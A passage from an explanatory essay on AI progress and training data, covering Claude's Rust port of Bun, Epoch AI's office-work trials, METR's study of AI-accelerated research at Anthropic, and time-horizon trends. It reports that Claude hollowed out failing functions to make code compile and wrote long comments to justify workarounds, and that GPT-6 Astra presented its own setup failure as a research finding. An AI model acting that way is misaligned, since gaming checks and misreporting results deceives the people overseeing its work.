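Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's usual patterns in Rust, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then went through the code to work out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, because Rust requires this information and the Zig code did not specify it. Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448.

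For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the translation and two others reviewed it. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to find reasons it was wrong. In one case they caught a mistake that would have freed the same memory twice, in code that compiled and looked reasonable.

None of the code worked when the agents finished translating it. After some restructuring, the compiler listed about 16,000 errors, which 64 copies of Claude worked through in parallel. The agents then moved on to Bun's test suite. The first full run on Bun's build servers had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files still had failures, and eventually the tests passed on all six versions of Bun, for Linux, macOS and Windows.

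This was possible because the old program specified what the new one should do, down to the behaviour of individual functions, and because Bun's tests, with about a million assertions, were in TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version unchanged. The billing system has neither advantage, and a perfect port of it would reproduce the incorrect invoices.

The checks also let Sumner divide a year's work into thousands of small jobs. Under the simple model of failure used earlier, a single mistake ruins a long task, but here code that fails to compile or fails a test just goes back to an agent. A project can therefore be much longer than an agent's time horizon if reliable checks catch mistakes along the way.

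Even so, Claude found ways to follow its instructions literally without doing what Sumner intended. When he asked it to get the code to compile, it replaced functions that contained errors with empty ones. It also wrote long comments to justify questionable workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and both problems stopped within a few hours. Compiling was a weak check on its own, and Sumner had to watch the agents to notice these problems.

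Bun's rewrite in Rust took 11 days, which removed another common source of messiness by leaving much less time for the original program to change. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites usually overrun because other engineers keep adding features to the old version, and the new version then needs those features too. A rewrite planned for nine months may take 18 months, or more than two years.

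The new version of Bun is in wide use. Willison (2026) found an unreleased version of Bun and the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Passing tests was evidently good enough for a program that runs on millions of devices, although users may still find bugs that the tests missed.

The rewrite shows how much agents can do when a project is large but easy to check. It tells us less about the effect of scarce training data, because models have been trained on plenty of Rust and Bun's original code was public. So it can't show whether agents would do as well on a private program in an obscure language, even with excellent tests.

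### Office work at Epoch AI

Epoch AI gave AI models tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. This still counts as failure, because Epoch would have sent all of their work back for changes.

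The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis than on tasks that called for judgment. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's graphics and was asked to design another. It put too much information in its chart, while a human designer made a simple one. More context would probably not have helped, since the model already had the examples. It was worse than the designer at seeing what the examples had in common, or at judging whether its own chart was easy to read.

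GPT-6 Astra made a different mistake in a pilot experiment. It set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An experienced researcher would probably have suspected the setup first, but the agent had no failed test or error message to show that its conclusion was wrong.

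Some tasks are no longer in this category. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the evaluation because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports on a second round, held in November, in which none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

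The 17-point gap between two models with similar benchmark scores is hard to explain by messiness alone, because both faced the same vague instructions and lack of automatic checks. The way Anthropic and OpenAI made their models must have prepared one better than the other for this kind of work. Different training data is an obvious possibility, but the training method could also be the cause. Benchmarks don't seem to measure whatever made the difference.

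### Research at Anthropic

Epoch tested models working alone, but at AI companies the models work alongside hundreds of engineers who can supply missing context and catch mistakes. From August to October 2026, a small METR team studied how this had affected research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about 15 interviews over 11 weeks and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

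METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

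Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. If the 80% estimate is right, Anthropic's pace without AI help would have been only about 1.2 times its earlier pace.

Success is measured mostly on tasks with clear answers, but the research at Anthropic that produced it involves vague goals, expensive experiments and a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down. AI evidently helps with such work even if it can't do all of it alone, because people can handle the parts where context or judgment matters most. AI might therefore speed up a project as a whole even if messiness limits which jobs a company can hand over to it completely.

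Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it contained confidential information that might help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

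The redactions make it much harder to tell whether data or messiness is the limit. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included measurements of reinforcement learning and the amount of training compute spent on each kind of task. Comparing those amounts with progress on each kind of task could show whether extra practice had stopped helping anywhere. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the published version. Readers therefore can't tell whether METR ruled out a data shortage or simply saw no sign of one.

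Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the results already meet Anthropic's definition of dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier rate. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

The amount of code engineers produce is a less useful measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents must have at least doubled what a researcher gets done, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. The maintainers' reviews suggest caution, since code that passes tests may still be wordy or badly organised.

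### Which failures more data would fix

The failures in these projects have at least four causes, and more data would help with some much more than others.

| Cause | Example | Would more training data help? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing context | METR's five-minute issue | General data: little. The project's own records: yes. |
| Vague goals | Anthropic's least-specified coding tasks | Probably, if someone can judge the results. |
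| Weak checks | Patches that pass tests but break other code | Partly. Better tests or more review may be necessary first. |
| Unfamiliar skills | Epoch's cluttered graphic | Probably, if the data covers the missing skill. |

General training can't supply missing context, but it could teach an agent to read old bug reports before changing anything, or to ask the maintainer a question. Asking would have helped on METR's five-minute issue if the maintainer was available to answer.

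Agents' trouble with vague goals looks more like a training problem than it did in 2025, because Claude improved quickly on loosely specified coding tasks. An agent can learn what people usually mean by a short request, and which choices are important enough to check with them. But some requests are vague because the people making them haven't decided what they want. If the sales and accounts departments disagree about when a discount should appear on an invoice, the agent can point out the disagreement but can't learn the answer from other companies' code.

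The case for more data is clearest for unfamiliar skills. Designers could record how they simplify a chart, and researchers could record how they find what went wrong in an experiment, including the explanations they rejected. Large differences between models with similar benchmark scores suggest that developers can already improve such skills. The companies don't publish enough about how they trained the models to show whether further improvement needs more examples or better training methods.

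Weak checks let bad patches through, and a model trained with those checks learns to write similar patches. For public projects, maintainers' reviews could provide a better training signal than tests alone. For the billing fault, the company's accountants could work through a few hundred invoices by hand. Their results would give the agent a test for this repair and a model developer one more training task. But the next company's billing rules would be different, so its accountants would have to repeat much of the work.

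## What the pace of progress shows

Data like the accountants' hand-checked invoices takes a long time to collect. If AI developers depended on such data and were running short of it, progress should be slowing. The longest record of AI progress in software work is METR's series of time horizons, and so far it shows growth speeding up.

### Doubling times since 2019

METR's 2025 paper found that the best time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In August 2025, Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published by Redwood Research, divided the record into shorter periods and found faster growth in the recent ones. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger task set, which made recent growth look faster still. The latest estimate of the doubling time, from Kinniment and colleagues in November 2026, is 3.6 months.

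| Published | Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | Long-run average | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 2025 to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024, old tasks | 109 days | 10-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024, new tasks | 89 days | 17-fold |
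| Kinniment and colleagues, November 2026 | Recent models | about 110 days | 10-fold |

The increase in doubling time from 89 days to 110 in the last two rows may not reflect a real slowdown, because changing the tasks can move the estimate by about as much. For the same period, METR's old tasks gave 109 days and its new ones gave 89. Estimates for short periods also depend on a few models. Greenblatt pointed out that the fast growth in 2025 could have come from a single jump with OpenAI's o3, followed by progress at closer to the old rate.

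### How the task set affects the trend

METR's January update added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. METR also changed its testing software, which had little effect. The new set lowered the estimated time horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214. OpenAI released those two models 877 days apart, so the horizon doubled every 188 days between them on the old tasks and every 148 days on the new ones, although neither model had changed.

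A task set also becomes less informative as models improve. Once the best models solve nearly everything in it, their horizons depend on a few very long tasks and are more sensitive to small choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older models. A 20% cut equals about a month of growth at the recent pace.

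The trend also depends on how task length relates to difficulty, which Fithian estimated from the data with the formula

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · f(log₂ t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the human time, as in METR's formula, α is the AI system's ability, β is a constant, and f converts t into difficulty for AI. In METR's version, f is a straight line. Fithian's f is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a small gain in ability is enough to take a system from 2-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks.

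Leading models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024. On METR's new tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 5 minutes in May 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 57 minutes in February 2025, a doubling every 82 days. The horizon then doubled about every 110 days until November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes. Some slowing after early 2025 was likely however much data developers had, because the easy stretch was over. The 110-day figure also matches the pace METR measured a year afterwards, so there is no sign of further slowing. But the figure is imprecise, because METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, which would allow a doubling time between 74 and 173 days.

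As ErnestScribbler's check suggested, most errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. For instance, taking people's failed attempts into account raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If every task took people twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose METR measures a rise in the time horizon from 1 hour to 16 hours over 16 months, a doubling every 4 months. If the longest tasks would take ordinary engineers twice as long as METR's testers, the horizon has really risen to 32 hours and doubled every 3.2 months. If those tasks take half as long as METR estimated, the horizon has risen only to 8 hours and doubled every 5.3 months. Overestimates that grow with task length could therefore make slowing growth look steady.

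### How soon a slowdown would show

Even with perfect timings, METR's data may not reveal a slowdown quickly. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* describes four growth curves that fit the data from the January task set about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Suppose that a year ago the doubling time lengthened from 4 months to 6. The horizon would have doubled twice since then instead of three times, so it would now be half as long as the old trend predicts. The upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 2.3 times the central estimate, so a twofold shortfall in a single model could easily be noise. Researchers would need results from several models to detect the slowdown, which might be more than a year old by then.

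Comparing horizons from different task sets can also make progress appear to slow when it hasn't. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's February estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66. In November the best public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new tasks, but these tasks are harder, so the two horizons aren't on the same scale. Comparing them directly gives a doubling time of about eight months, slower than the average since 2019. The 3.6-month estimate is better evidence of the current pace.

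### Forecasts of a jump or a slowdown

Before 2025, some people expected a large increase in reinforcement learning to produce a jump in AI's software ability. Greenblatt had found the arguments reasonably compelling, and gave an 8-hour time horizon by August 2025 as an example of what very fast progress might have looked like. GPT-5's horizon that month was a little over 2 hours on the tasks METR then used. Progress had been faster than the historical average, but without the expected jump.

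Greenblatt then predicted that horizons would double about every 170 days for the next two years, a rate that would take them to two working weeks around the start of 2028. METR's November figure of 110 days suggests that he underestimated the pace. But growth at his rate from 214 minutes, GPT-5's horizon on the January tasks, would have reached about 24 hours by November 2026, close to the 27 that METR reported. METR was using harder tasks by then, so the agreement may be accidental. His forecast period also doesn't end until August 2027.

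Another forecast, from early 2026, was that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because, as in the data model described earlier, developers can't keep multiplying the share of their computing that they spend on reinforcement learning. In one version, the doubling time was back to seven months by the end of 2026. That looks wrong on METR's figures, but it is too early to judge whether growth will slow in 2027. In May 2026 another forecaster expected growth to slow "quite soon". METR had not measured a slowdown half a year later, but "quite soon" is vague enough to include the next few months.

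Cotra's forecasts show how hard it has become to settle such questions. In January 2026 her median forecast for the time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 60% chance of between 15 and 40. In March she raised it to more than 100 hours. When METR tested Opus 4.6 in February, it could already solve 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time. The 27 hours in November is much closer to her first forecast. But she was predicting performance on tasks like those in METR's older suite, which can't reliably measure horizons that long, so her revision may still have been right.

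Cotra also argued that the time horizon might stop being a useful measure at this length. A one-hour debugging job is hard to divide among people, but a month-long project usually consists of smaller pieces that a team can share. Agents that reliably finish two-week jobs might then manage far longer projects by writing plans and handing work to each other. If so, horizons could grow very quickly without any new training data, and rapid growth would be poor evidence that data was plentiful. Cotra doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

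The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, underestimated how much AI would speed up research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report that even the project's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by a factor of at least 1.7 by November 2026. They infer a speed-up of that size from METR's assessment of Anthropic.

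That speed-up could hide a data shortage. If AI assistance accounts for most of Anthropic's acceleration, all other factors combined changed the pace only slightly. Better algorithms and more computing power may have offset a slowdown from scarcer data.

### When one source of progress stalls

OpenAI's figures show that one source of progress can nearly stop while time horizons keep growing. In November 2026, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published measurements of how well the company's models predict text after pre-training, before any reinforcement learning. The measure is log-perplexity:

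log-perplexity = −(1/N) · Σ ln p

Here N is the number of tokens in the test text, and p is the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. The sum covers all N tokens, and a lower value means better predictions. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company kept out of training.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a line with one bend to these figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast. By the formula above, the probability a model typically gave the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the slow period and 17% a year in the fast one.

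Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that there was little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training stages and from reasoning. Over roughly the same years, the best time horizon rose from about 4 minutes to more than 5 hours. Nobody could have told from time horizons alone that OpenAI's pre-training had almost stopped improving.

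A shortage of text might have caused the stall, but OpenAI may also have preferred to spend its computing power on reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, a larger model from the middle of this period, scored about as well as the much later GPT-5.5. So OpenAI could still improve its models' predictions by training a bigger model.

The rapid improvement in 2026 is harder to reconcile with a fixed limit on text, because the amount of text on the internet did not jump that February. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures as evidence that pre-training still has room to improve. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published a similar falling curve for his company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Larger models, better algorithms, cleaner text or synthetic data could each have produced the improvement at OpenAI, and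 log-perplexity alone is not enough to tell them apart.

The shape of OpenAI's curve is also uncertain. With GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected the figures for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would hide some of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Toby Ord worries that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The sample could also favour newer models if OpenAI trained them on more of its other code.

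Rapid progress on the most popular benchmarks can hide slower progress elsewhere. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures but not on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test in which models have no external tools. Epoch suggests that developers have not aimed recent reinforcement learning at this kind of task. That would support the view that a shortage of training data limits AI, since progress sped up where developers trained models on similar tasks. But Epoch had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

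### Better data counts as better algorithms

Estimates of what drives AI progress usually divide it between computing power and algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a common scale and estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, meaning that training a model to a given level takes about a sixth as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

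Anything that improves a model without a larger training run can contribute to that gain, including using a new network design, removing bad text, or replacing carelessly written tests in a training environment. An estimate of this kind can keep rising because data is improving, but it would not show how much harder the next improvement in data will be.

Suppose that computing power for training grows fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, and that the combined 24-fold gain makes time horizons double every 3.6 months. Suppose also that better data and better algorithms in the narrow sense each contribute a factor of about 2.4 to the sixfold gain, a split invented for illustration. If data stopped improving, the combined gain would fall to about tenfold a year and the doubling time would lengthen to 5 months. That would be a serious slowdown, but time horizons would still grow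 faster than they did on average from 2019 to 2025.

Kaplan writes that recent gains in capability have come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and public estimates of that number have typically been too high. Outsiders who overestimate the computing power used to train a model will credit computing power with gains that came from algorithms or data.

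Kaplan's figure also makes it less likely that the amount of public text was limiting those models. The training run that Villalobos and colleagues expected to use up that text would need 500 times as many operations. With the same balance between model size and text, a run of 10^26 operations would need about 13 trillion tokens, out of a stock of some 300 trillion. Developers often train smaller models on more text than this, so the real amount could be several times higher, but most of the stock would still be unused. The quality of the text and the supply of training environments could still have been limits.

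Algorithms are also hard to separate from computing power, because some help more in larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with made-up numbers. A design called mixture of experts, which activates only part of the network for each token, might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10^25. Researchers would credit most of the later gain to computing power if they had measured the design only in small runs, but to the algorithm if they had measured it in large ones.

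Separating the effects of data and algorithms would take four training runs of the same size: one with the old data and old algorithm, one with only the data replaced, one with only the algorithm replaced, and one with both replaced. Suppose the models scored 40%, 50%, 50% and 70%, respectively. New data would add 10 points with the old algorithm but 20 with the new one, so no single figure would describe how much of the progress came from data.

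The RepoFactory experiment described earlier made part of this comparison. In an outside estimate, its gain would have counted as algorithmic, although only the data had changed. The leading companies keep secret most of the details outsiders would need to make the same comparison for their models.

### Computing power as the limit

Although Kaplan gives algorithms most of the credit for recent gains, he calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. These views are compatible because researchers need computing power to test ideas for better algorithms, and an idea that helps only in large runs needs a large, expensive trial.

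Producing good training data also takes computing power, because developers filter new tasks by having models attempt them, as Fu and colleagues did. A developer with more chips could filter more tasks and train its model for longer. An apparent shortage of data may therefore be partly a shortage of chips.

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, may soon lose access to chips in overseas data centres. If it loses all access, it expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). This suggests that data alone does not set the company's pace.

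But this doesn't show that computing power limits Moonshot today, because a large enough cut in chips would make them the limit for almost any AI company, whatever had limited it before. It would be more useful to know whether extra chips would speed Moonshot up if it had no new tasks or text to use them on, but the forecast doesn't cover that. The time between releases is also a rough measure of progress, since a company can wait longer and release a bigger improvement.

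METR's assessment suggests that training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic. But if AI assistants are suggesting more experiments than before, a shortage of chips to run those experiments could become the next limit.

### How closely open models follow

Moonshot's models are close behind the best American ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that in early December Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The best downloadable American model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind.

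A likely reason for the short lag is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's output. Once a closed model can do some kind of work, other developers can use it to generate thousands of examples, including examples of work that no person recorded. They still need computing power, but their data shortage is much smaller than the one the closed model's developer faced.

The lag alone can't show how much distillation contributes, because developers of open models also use published methods and build their own training environments. Computing power can't be the only other factor, since Amazon presumably has access to far more chips than Moonshot, yet Amazon's model is further behind. The lag is also measured only against models that the public can use, and OpenAI's log-perplexity figures include an internal model that predicts code better than any it has released.

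Distillation also works best where tests can identify the stronger model's correct answers, as they can for a port but not for the billing fault. A model that is three months behind on benchmarks could therefore be much further behind on messy work.

If the crackdown on distillation works, it will partly test whether copied output was an important source of training data for open models. If it was, they should fall further behind. But the US is also restricting access to chips, so it will be hard to tell which of the two caused a longer lag.
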